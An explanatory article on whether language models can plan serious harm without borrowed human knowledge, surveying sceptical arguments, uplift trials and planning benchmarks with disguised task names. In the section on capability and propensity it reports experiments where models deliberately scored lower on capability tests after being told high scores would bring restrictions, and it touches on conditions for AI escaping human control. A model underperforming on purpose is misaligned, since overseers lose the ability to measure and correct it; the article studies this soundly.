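# Harmful planning by language models and its dependence on borrowed human knowledge

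## What "borrowed knowledge" and "independent planning" mean

A large language model is a computer program trained to produce text using an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. Developers and governments test whether such models could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Another worry is that a model could plan such harm by itself. Some researchers reply that it could not, because a model has only what people wrote down and cannot learn independently. Both the worry and the reply depend on words with several senses, especially "independent", and a test result that settles the question in one sense can be irrelevant in another.

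### Where a model's knowledge comes from

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet. A language model is mostly trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text before it. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. After pre-training, the model can output rules of grammar and facts of chemistry that nobody wrote into the program, because the weights that produce such statements also predict text well.

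In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may reflect people's preferences or come from a check on correctness, for instance of a mathematical answer or a piece of code. Because a correctness check rewards any method that passes, the model may learn methods that nobody ever wrote down, and so may be more than a store of human writing.

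Borrowed knowledge is the knowledge that a model has from human sources, and it arrives by three routes:

- **Training.** Stored knowledge is what a model can state from training alone, with no documents or search.
- **Look-up.** The model searches the web or a database while it works on the task.
- **The user.** Someone pastes a manual, a floor plan or a half-finished plan into the prompt.

Retrieved knowledge is everything the model reads during the task, whether the model found it or the user provided it. Who provided it still matters, because developers need different measures for each source. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data and switch off the search tool, but neither measure stops a user from providing a document they already have.

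A prompt can contain a task as well as facts. In-context learning means picking up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) studied it in GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 had no documents to consult and answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% after one worked example and 71.2% after several. It could also use a new word in a sentence after seeing its definition once.

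Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from training. The difference matters for planning because a model that only recognises familiar tasks should perform worse when testers disguise them. Testers therefore build obfuscated tasks, replacing the meaningful names with random strings but keeping the logic the same.

### From a model to an agent

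A model by itself turns an input into an output and stops. An agent is a model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, receives the results and continues. The harness, which Bengio and colleagues call "scaffolding", is the software around the model that makes this loop possible. It gives the model memory, a budget and tools, which may include a web browser or control of a computer.

A harness can supply human knowledge about planning as well as pass messages back and forth. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a harness for everyday errands that has the model split a long request into an ordered list of subtasks. It keeps the original request as the goal that every subtask must serve, and it gives later subtasks the accumulated state of the work but not the full record of earlier ones. The designers built in these features to address known problems with overloaded requests, drifting goals and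 lost state. Testers who evaluate the whole agent will credit this planning knowledge to the model unless they are careful.

### Knowledge, plan and execution

Suppose a company has to move its warehouse across town without stopping deliveries. It needs to know how many pallets fit in a truck, which racks can be taken apart, and what the fire rules at the new site allow. It also needs a plan that puts the steps in an order that works. For example, the new racks must be up before the first pallet arrives, and the fast-selling goods should probably move last. Finally, somebody has to carry out the plan, even when a truck breaks down.

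*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinctions for language models, using flight booking as an example. Planning is deciding what steps to take and in what order, execution is carrying them out, and knowledge is information about the types of steps and how to combine them. The paper adds that some of this knowledge may be tacit. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing, such as a forklift driver's sense that a load is about to shift. Bengio and colleagues report that current systems can already supply some kinds of tacit knowledge for laboratory work, although a model of text might be expected to lack it.

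A harmful project also requires knowledge, planning and execution, and a model can be capable of some of these without the others. Sinha and colleagues showed this by giving models both the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The plan was a list of words, one per turn, and the model had to look up each word's number and keep a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. The models had to answer at once in this test, and reasoning first greatly improves performance. In a related test, the 2025 model GPT-5 executed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn in its reasoning mode. So a model that fails a long task may have failed at execution, and the failure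 alone doesn't show that it can't plan.

Conversely, a model may execute each step well but follow a bad plan. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on agents for long tasks, plans a model makes before acting routinely violate constraints that only appear once execution starts. Many systems therefore alternate between planning and acting. Others split the work between components. *Plan-and-Act* (2025) presents a web agent in which one component plans and another turns the plan into concrete actions.

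Different parties can supply different parts of the work. A model might write a plan that people carry out, or a person might give a finished plan to an agent that only executes it. In either case, it would be misleading to attribute the whole act to the model.

### Independent of what?

Independent planning can mean planning without a person's direction, without a known method to follow, or without looking up help. The warehouse example shows that planning can be independent in one of these senses but not in another.

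| Who is planning the move | Does a person direct the steps? | Is there a known method? | Does the model look things up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager puts questions to a chatbot that has no search | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent with a browser gets the moving date and does the rest | No | Yes | Yes |
| A manager and a model with search plan a kind of move that nobody has made before | Yes | No | Yes |
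| An agent without search gets the date for an ordinary move | No | Yes | No |

One could reasonably call the planning in any of these rows independent. The last row is the most likely to mislead. The agent looks fully independent because it works alone and has nothing to read, but it may well be taking its whole method from training, since people have moved warehouses many times and written about it. Cutting off search removes one source of borrowed knowledge, but the agent still has what it learned in training.

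Definitions in the literature tend to cover one sense of independent planning. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines autonomous planning as developing and executing multi-step strategies "with little or no human guidance". This definition covers how much humans direct the planning but not where the method came from. Human direction is also a matter of degree, since somebody usually sets the goal.

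*HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, with one model that plans and another that acts in the game. The planning is partly independent and partly reliant on human knowledge. The planner receives no expert route or fixed sequence of subtasks, and it chooses each subtask as it goes, based on the final objective and what has happened so far. But people set the objective and restrict the planner to subtasks that the acting model can perform, each with its own conditions for completion and failure. Players have also written a great deal about Minecraft, so the planner may have already known a method even though nobody gave it one.

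### Three meanings of "at scale"

People who worry about harm at scale may mean one plan that harms many people, such as a single badly ordered warehouse move that delays the parcels of a hundred thousand customers. They may also mean many plans that copies of a model run at once, such as two hundred copies of an agent moving two hundred branches in the same week. Or they may mean one long plan, such as a move with three thousand steps that depend on each other.

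These make very different demands on a model. A plan that affects many people can be quite short, and its reach depends more on the target than on the planner's skill. A long plan, by contrast, depends on reliability. Sinha and colleagues work out how much, under the simplifying assumption that a model gets each step right with the same probability *p* and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing *t* steps without error is then *p* multiplied by itself *t* times, and the length at which that chance falls to some level *s* is

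*H* ≈ ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

With *s* at one half, a model that is right 99% of the time per step can reach about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can reach about 693. That gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a short test, but it makes the feasible plan ten times as long.

The researchers' own experiments showed that the assumption is too simple. Models can correct mistakes, which lengthens the horizon. They can also get worse as they go. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell, except in models that reasoned before answering.

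When many copies of a model attempt a task, however, poor reliability may be enough. If each of 500 copies has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99%, provided that they fail independently. Copies of one model quite possibly don't, since they share the same weights and may well fail at the same step. Even so, a model too unreliable to manage a warehouse could still cause harm through a large number of cheap attempts.

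### Uplift

Much of the evidence on misuse concerns people who use a model. Its central measure is uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the best alternative, usually internet search. Participants in these trials are often novices, meaning people with little or no training in the field tested.

Take an invented trial in which 100 novices each have a day to write a workable plan for the warehouse move. Fifty of them have the internet, and 10 succeed, which is 20%. The other fifty have a language model as well, and 15 succeed, which is 30%. The uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference and 1.5 as a ratio. Now give them a much harder move, on which 1 of 50 succeeds with the internet and 3 of 50 with the model. The difference shrinks to 4 points while the ratio doubles to 3. Whoever quotes only the ratio will make the model's help look larger on the hard task,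 and whoever quotes only the difference will make it look smaller. (Three successes against one could also easily be luck.)

Uplift measures how much a model helps a person who directs the work throughout. A model could provide a lot of uplift by explaining things clearly and still be very bad at planning alone. A trial that finds no uplift among novices also does not test what an agent can do without human direction.

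### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's ability to plan something harmful is separate from its tendency to do so. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. More capability improves performance or leaves it unchanged, but a propensity has to fall within a suitable range. For example, a mover can be too cautious to finish a job or so bold that they break things. The paper therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper bound on a scale from −3 to +3. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that capabilities and propensities together predict performance better than capabilities alone.

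Actual harm would also require opportunity. In discussing systems that escape human control, Bengio and colleagues list three conditions: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the access it would need.

The subject here is capability. Evidence that a model can plan a harmful project is not evidence that it will start one unasked, and a model with no tendency to start one can still be dangerous if a user wants to do harm. Bengio and colleagues define capability as what a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. Those conditions include the harness and elicitation, which is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. Outside testers using a better harness have reportedly found greater hacking ability in some models than the developers had measured before release.

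A model's tendencies can also distort measurements of its planning ability. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after experimenters told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A low planning score is therefore weak evidence of inability unless the evaluators can show that they tried hard to raise it.

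## Arguments that a model of human text cannot plan harm independently

In August 2024 the University of Bath announced that large language models "pose no existential threat to humanity", because they cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from different claims, some of which could be true even if others are false. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, believes that models retrieve plans instead of making them. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare models to libraries and markets, which pass on human knowledge without being agents. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a historian of weapons programmes, argues that the hardest part of weapons work was never written down.

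### The Bath and Darmstadt claim

The dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of this research, gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Perhaps the ability to plan an attack can emerge in the same way.

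According to Berti and colleagues, a team from Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt tested this idea by giving 22 tasks to models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) with no worked examples in the prompt. The models did only marginally better than random guessing, except on questions about Hindu knowledge, which a model can answer from memory, and on a grammar test with nonsense words, which requires only linguistic skill. The team concluded that in-context learning, memory and linguistic skill can together explain what models can and cannot do, with no hidden ability to reason or plan.

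On this account, a model that seems to understand social situations is learning the task from examples in its prompt. Because someone has to supply those examples, the university calls the models controllable, predictable and safe. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the researchers, said the fear that a model will do something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous" is not valid.

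The researchers claim that models won't develop hazardous planning unprompted, which does not rule out people deliberately using a model to cause harm. Tayyar Madabushi mentioned fake news and fraud as risks, and Iryna Gurevych, who led the team, said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

Even this claim goes beyond what the experiments showed, because the Bath and Darmstadt team tested models from 2023 or earlier, before developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Berti and colleagues think newer models call the findings into question, citing OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. That score is also limited evidence, since a model could answer many science questions from memory, an ability the Bath and Darmstadt team already accept that models have. Repeating the original experiment with newer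 models would be a better check.

Researchers also dispute whether abilities appear suddenly at all. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose work the survey discusses, argued that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that GPT-3's arithmetic improves smoothly once testers give partial credit. Berti and colleagues object that this partial credit is too generous. A model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. But the survey also describes an analysis by Sun and Wang of several thousand models, which found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. This dispute is mostly about how much warning evaluators would get, because a model that became good at planning gradually would end up just as good at it as one that improved suddenly.

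### Approximate retrieval

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes what models do as "universal approximate retrieval". A model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of its training text, whereas a database returns exactly what someone stored in it. The model can therefore produce text that nobody wrote, but it can't be relied on to reproduce any text exactly. Kambhampati sees nothing in this process that amounts to principled reasoning, which often requires searching through alternatives.

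He divides planning into two parts. A planner needs knowledge of the possible actions, including what each one requires and changes, along with standard recipes and past cases. It must then assemble this knowledge into an executable plan, in which the steps don't undo each other or compete for the same resources. Models are good at supplying the knowledge, he says, and many papers that claim to show planning have mistaken this for the assembly. The mistake is easy to make with plans like those for a wedding, which nobody intends to execute directly. He also mentions travel guidebooks, mostly extracted from language models, which disappointed buyers who took them for usable plans.

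His main evidence is that GPT-4 solved 30% of problems in Blocks World, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, but did far worse after his group disguised the names. Ordinary planning software had no trouble with the disguise. He also warns about people who keep prompting a model until it gives the answer they already know is right. He compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. In his group's experiments, asking models to check their own plans made performance worse, because the models accepted bad plans and rejected good ones.

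Kambhampati proposes having the model suggest plans while a separate, reliable program checks them and sends back the errors. This makes his view less reassuring about harm, because a model that cannot plan alone could still be part of a system that can. Nobody has a reliable checker for most harmful projects, but in computing a model can often find out whether something works by running it. Kambhampati notes that interpreters, the programs that run code, make models' suggestions more useful by pinpointing syntax errors.

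His group has since extended the criticism to reasoning models, which write intermediate text before they answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) warns that treating this text as thinking may give people a false sense of what the models can do. Quanta Magazine reports a study in which cutting half of the intermediate text barely hurt performance. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues instead that models do reason, although it agrees that they do not understand anything in the philosophically demanding sense.

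An assessment of harm depends heavily on whether models can still make working plans when the problem is unfamiliar, and Kambhampati's account implies that they mostly can't. Whether their planning counts as "reasoning" probably doesn't matter, because a retrieved plan that works is as dangerous as a reasoned one.

### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) that large models belong in the same class as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know, and that it is a mistake to see them as intelligent agents. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

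One argument against considering models agents is that, unlike people and other animals, they can't perceive a changing world and act on it, build new pictures of it, revise those pictures as evidence comes in, or set themselves new goals. On this view, models "simply sample and generate text and images", and making them larger won't change this. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay that builds on the same work, calls it a category error to think of large models as developing into self-motivated agents.

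The article concedes that models can reorganise information in novel ways and might reveal patterns that no individual person could see. The researchers also see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day have the abilities they list, but they think all current systems are very far from having them.

Their account describes a model on its own better than it describes an agent, because an agent's loop is at least a crude way of perceiving a changing world and acting on it, even if someone else chose the goal.

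A technology can do serious damage without being an agent. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks, which reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the trouble behind the 2008 crisis was building. They expect large models to also have profound effects, "for good and ill".

### The argument as numbered premises

Put together, these views suggest an argument like this:

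1. Everything a model knows comes from people.
2. A system with no new knowledge cannot make a new plan.
3. Serious harm requires a new plan.
4. What looks like planning ability is in-context learning, so a person has to provide the instructions or examples.
5. Harmful projects also require practical skill that isn't in any text, so a model can neither have it nor pass it on.

Therefore, a model cannot plan serious harm independently.

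None of the researchers above defends the whole list. Premises 1 to 3 support the conclusion only when taken together, while premises 4 and 5 each support it separately.

Premise 1 was close to true of the models that the Bath and Darmstadt team tested, but it is less true of newer ones, since reinforcement learning can lead them to methods that nobody wrote down. An agent also learns from the results of its own actions, such as an error message after a failed command. Farrell and colleagues stress how much human judgement goes into even the newest models, including ratings by tens of thousands of workers. That's a fair point, but someone can write a test for a correct answer without knowing how to reach it.

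### Does a new plan need new knowledge?

Premise 2 is false as a general rule. Suppose a warehouse move consists of ten familiar jobs. They can be ordered in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways. A rule that the racks must be up before the first pallet arrives removes half of these, and other rules remove more. Someone who knows every job and every rule still has to find an order that works for the building, and it may be one that nobody has ever used.

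The planning software in Kambhampati's comparison gets all of its knowledge from people, who tell it what each action requires and changes, yet it finds plans that it was never given. The argument therefore depends on whether language models can also assemble borrowed knowledge into new plans, which premise 2 doesn't establish.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an". To write "an" before "accountant", a model must already represent the noun in some way. The smallest models always chose "a", while the version with 14 billion weights got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The researchers found internal features that represented the coming noun, and altering them changed the probability of the correct article. This is very limited planning, and the same features seem to represent the noun in other contexts. But it shows that a model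 producing one word at a time can use information about a word it hasn't written yet.

Other results support the sceptics. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tested models on logic problems in which they had to choose the next step of a proof from several branches. Accuracy fell sharply as the problems became more complex, and OpenAI's o3 seemed to do no better than chance when it had to look 300 or 512 steps ahead. Few human planners could look 300 steps ahead either, so the result doesn't rule out plans of ordinary length. Whether models can plan may not have a single answer, since *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports evidence of two distinct planning abilities.

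### Does harm need a new method?

Premise 3 is the easiest to reject, because people who do serious harm usually borrow their methods. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, discuss the Norwegian extremist who carried out the 2011 attacks. He had no real scientific training, and according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, he relied heavily on information he found online. He had to adapt it and deal with unexpected problems, but he didn't need to make any new scientific discoveries.

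A related argument is that a model adds no risk if it offers nothing new. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quotes a US commission on biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon because they "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet.

Information that is already known can still be new to the person who asks for it, which is why most people learn from textbooks. A model can also save someone weeks of searching or explain a passage they would have misread. A laboratory trial with novices is a much better way to test whether this help provides practical uplift than asking whether the facts were already online.

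*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* makes a better point when it says that information is only one step toward harm, which doesn't occur until someone builds and releases something. New methods also matter where defenders have already dealt with the old ones. For example, once a company has fixed a published flaw in its software, an attacker who knows only that flaw needs a target that hasn't installed the fix. So a model limited to known methods would be less dangerous against well-defended targets, but many targets are not well defended.

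### Is in-context learning enough for planning?

The Bath and Darmstadt team attribute what models can do to in-context learning, and they treat this explanation as reassuring. But the explanation doesn't remove the abilities. If a model can plan once it has seen two examples, anyone with two examples can get it to plan.

The team's conclusion that models are controllable therefore depends on who controls them. The University of Bath says that models cannot master new skills "without explicit instruction". That is reassuring if the danger is a model acting on its own initiative, but it offers little protection against a user willing to give the instruction. A person doesn't have to give the instruction each time, either. A harness can prompt a model to break its goal into steps, one model can write instructions for another, and an agent can read a guide it found in a search. A person may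 have written the harness or the guide long before, with no particular project in mind.

In-context learning could be enough for an unfamiliar project only if a model can learn a new task from its prompt, not just recognise one it already knows. A description of the project's rules might then suffice, although the model would still have to apply them reliably over many steps.

Examining models' internal mechanisms might eventually help resolve the disagreement. In their survey, Berti and colleagues follow Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who argue that benchmark scores alone can't show that an ability is emergent. A model has absorbed so much human material that it may score well only by interpolating between things it has read. Berti and colleagues therefore look for a simple internal mechanism that explains the ability, and for evidence that interfering with the mechanism changes the behaviour.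 Researchers have begun to find such evidence for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues listed haven't been tested this way, so neither side can say much about how models do them.

### Skill that is not in the text

Premise 5 rests on the history of biological weapons programmes. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued from past programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, that gathering the relevant information and expertise does not guarantee success. She and a colleague had interviewed former weapons scientists, technicians and managers from both countries. On the podcast Hear This Idea, she described a Soviet facility that recruited leading virologists in the 1970s. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from people who already did it. Former American scientists, who had started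 from nothing, told her it took them about two decades.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes another Soviet case. A factory in Kazakhstan received extensive protocols and samples from the institute that had designed an anthrax weapon, but production still took five years. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the protocol to the local equipment and conditions then took years more testing.

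Some of the missing knowledge belonged to individuals, who may not have known they had it, and some belonged to teams and tended to disappear when they split up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that even error-free AI advice is just more written information, and that a novice could not spot any errors it did contain. Experts would get more out of it, but would still have to test everything in the laboratory. George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, summarises her view that new tools also require new expertise.

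One of her anecdotes is a useful warning about expert opinion. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a particular weapon, and he said of course they could. She then asked him to go through the process stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else they would have to know, and by the end he had changed his mind.

Brent and McKelvey reply that safety assessments should stop relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They break this knowledge down into separate capabilities that a model could explain in words, and list what they call elements of success for technical projects. Their evidence includes the extremist's own notes, in which he wrote down much of the practical judgement he had acquired. They also held dialogues with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task.

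Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If tacit knowledge means knowledge that no one has put into words, nothing a model can explain counts as a tacit barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this definition is too narrow because it leaves out skills people can learn only by working together.

The remaining disagreement is about facts, and neither side's cases settle it. Brent and McKelvey chose a man who succeeded, and his project involved chemistry rather than living organisms. People who tried something similar and failed left less of a record. Brent and McKelvey's dialogues also tested what the models wrote without testing what a reader could do with it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases are failures and delays that are better documented, but they come from secret state programmes with military aims, decades before anyone could question a model in the middle of an experiment. Bengio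 and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether harmful AI capabilities mainly help experts or enable novices.

Even if she is right, her argument is mainly a reason to think that people would struggle to carry out a plan, not that a model couldn't write one. It also applies much less to cyberattacks, where an agent can do the practical work itself and learn from what goes wrong.

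### What each side predicts

The sceptics' claims lead to different predictions, so a result that refutes one might not refute the others. The right-hand column lists what one would expect to see if each claim is wrong.

| Sceptical claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent new abilities come from in-context learning, memory and linguistic skill (University of Bath) | Without examples or detailed instructions, even newer models fail at complex planning | Newer models make workable plans from a bare goal |
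| Models retrieve approximately (Kambhampati) | Scores collapse on obfuscated tasks, and models can't reliably check their own plans | Better models do nearly as well on obfuscated tasks as on familiar ones |
| Models pass on human knowledge and are not agents (Farrell and colleagues) | Models do worst on rare or entirely new problems, and depend on people to direct them | Models solve problems that no person had solved, or agents complete long simulated attacks alone |
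| Models add no risk because they offer no new information (the US commission quoted in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*) | People with a model do no better than people with the internet | People with a model do better, although the facts were already online |
| Practical skill is the main barrier (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley) | Novices fail in the laboratory even with correct written advice, and experts benefit more | Novices with a model complete laboratory work that novices with the internet cannot |

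## Planning tests with familiar and disguised tasks

If Kambhampati is right that models retrieve plans approximately, their scores should fall sharply when researchers disguise a familiar problem. Formal planning, a branch of AI, suits this test because researchers can rename everything in a problem without changing its solution, and a program can check whether a proposed plan works.

### A delivery in three steps

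A formal planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into one where the goal holds.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck that has to deliver a package to London. Suppose the truck and package both start in Paris.

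| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load the package | The truck and the package are in the same city | The package is on the truck and no longer in Paris |
| Drive to London | The truck is in Paris, and a route connects the cities | The truck is in London and no longer in Paris |
| Unload the package | The package is on the truck | The package is in the truck's city and no longer on the truck |

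A program called a validator goes through the plan one action at a time, checking each action's preconditions and updating the state. If a model proposes driving before loading, the validator rejects the plan at the second action, because the truck is in London and the package is still in Paris. A plan also fails if every action is possible but the package doesn't end up in London. No person judges whether the plan looks sensible, so a model gets no credit for a plan that is only plausible, like the wedding plans Kambhampati complains about.

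Test problems have the same form but can be far larger, with plans of more than a thousand steps. Researchers can also give them to classical planners, programs that search systematically for a sequence of steps that works.

### Why testers disguise the names

A model could solve the delivery problem without relying much on the rules, because people have written about many deliveries, and in nearly all of them someone loads the truck before driving it. An obfuscated task might replace "drive" with "k7wq" and "truck" with "zp41", which doesn't affect a solver that works from the rules. The disguise makes stored knowledge about trucks harder to use but leaves the retrieved knowledge in the prompt intact.

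Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs could handle any kind of problem. Classical planners ignore what names mean, so disguising the names doesn't change their scores.

Changing the names in a task doesn't hide its structure, however. A model that has read about many puzzles about pushing boxes around a grid may still recognise one with different names.

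### Results from 2023 and 2024

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam et al., 2023) found that the models of the time rarely produced valid plans on their own. The best, GPT-4, succeeded about 12% of the time on average. On Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, it solved 210 of 600 problems from a plain-English description with no worked example. When the researchers gave the actions misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block, GPT-4 solved one problem, and with random names it solved none.

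The problems were easy, with three to five blocks. The researchers gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 found a valid plan. But these people saw the familiar names, so the study doesn't show how much the disguise would have hurt their performance.

After further training on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their solutions, GPT-3 solved only 122 of the 600 test problems. The researchers also took 50 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 50 with misleading names, all of which GPT-4 had failed, and sent the validator's error messages back to the model up to 15 times per problem. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the ordinary problems but only 5 of those with misleading names. It seems to have needed the familiar names to use the corrections, even though the validator was reliable.

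In 2024, OpenAI released o1, an early model trained to reason at length. Kambhampati's group concluded in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) that o1 was fundamentally different from earlier language models and had some of the slower, more deliberate abilities that planning requires. They titled one section "From Approximate Retrieval to Approximate Reasoning".

### Language models against planning software

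Corrêa and colleagues ran a much harder test, which they have since updated with models from 2026. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains. The domains included painting floor tiles, running a lift, pushing boxes, and making sandwiches for children with allergies. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks.

Each model received the rules, the problem, worked examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't run a planner or test its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. Any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

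| Solver | Solved with familiar names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (a standard classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 behaved much as Kambhampati's account predicts, with a low score that fell to zero when the tasks were disguised. Contrary to that account, the number of problems Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell by less than 6%, and it almost matched the best classical planner. GPT-5's total fell by about a quarter and DeepSeek-R1's by about 40%, so familiar names still helped, though they helped some models much more than others.

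Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead with familiar names depends heavily on two domains, one about sandwiches and one about collecting spanners. Corrêa and colleagues note that models do especially well when the same pattern of actions repeats, as it does in both. In the other domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 of 270 problems and Gemini solved 156. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 of 45, while LAMA solved 34.

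But a model can be a capable planner without beating specialised software. Some of the valid plans were very long, including one from GPT-5 with 1,729 steps in the lift domain. The models used far more computing power than a classical planner, which ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds. DeepSeek-R1 requires more than 1,000 gibibytes of specialised memory. That makes a language model a poor choice for running lifts, but it would matter less to someone who has no planning software for their problem.

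### Did the model see through the disguise?

Gemini might have done well on the obfuscated tasks by recognising the familiar puzzles despite their random names. To check this, Corrêa and colleagues read the text that Gemini 3.1 Pro produced before its answers. The model consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure (Blocksworld, floor tiles, box pushing and package transport), but never the other four, which involved sandwiches, a lift, rovers and spanners.

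Gemini solved a net seven fewer problems with random names than with familiar ones, both in the four domains it recognised and in the four it didn't. Its total fell from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained the high score, the loss should have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

These results are good evidence against the simplest form of the retrieval explanation, in which a model recognizes a known puzzle and repeats its solution. The individual numbers are noisy because each model had only one attempt per problem. For example, Gemini solved four more transport problems with random names than with familiar ones, though the random names surely didn't make the problems easier.

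The model's intermediate text may also be an unreliable guide to how it reached its answer, as Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in their position paper against treating such text as thinking. If they are right, Gemini may have drawn on a familiar domain without naming it. The sorting of domains into recognised and unrecognised could therefore be wrong, but the comparison of scores with and without the disguise doesn't rely on the intermediate text.

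A model may also have learned general methods for such puzzles, which would help even when it doesn't recognise the particular puzzle. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used a well-known method that puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks. This wastes moves but always works. In such cases the model planned without a person's direction and without looking anything up, but it still followed a known method.

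In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) disguised Blocksworld as an abstract problem about rewriting a graph, a set of points joined by lines, rather than only changing the names. Nothing in the description suggested towers or gravity. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested its model, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini still found the shortest possible plans for large problems, but it began to fail at about 90 target blocks and failed consistently beyond 150. In the ordinary version, it found the shortest plans for problems with more than 100.

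They then made the ordinary problem harder by putting two target blocks in each tower, so the model could no longer treat every tower separately. Gemini still found a valid plan about 58% of the time, but the share of problems it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that it had learned an efficient strategy for separate towers and fell back on a wasteful one when that strategy didn't fit. A wasteful plan still works, which is usually what matters when assessing harm.

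### Kambhampati's current view

Kambhampati's group doesn't seem to have replied directly to Corrêa and colleagues. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that reasoning models work, but that his working hypothesis is still that they perform approximate retrieval, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. He thinks that most of the time these models probably haven't learned the general procedure for solving a type of problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and believes the company's model reasons as a human would.

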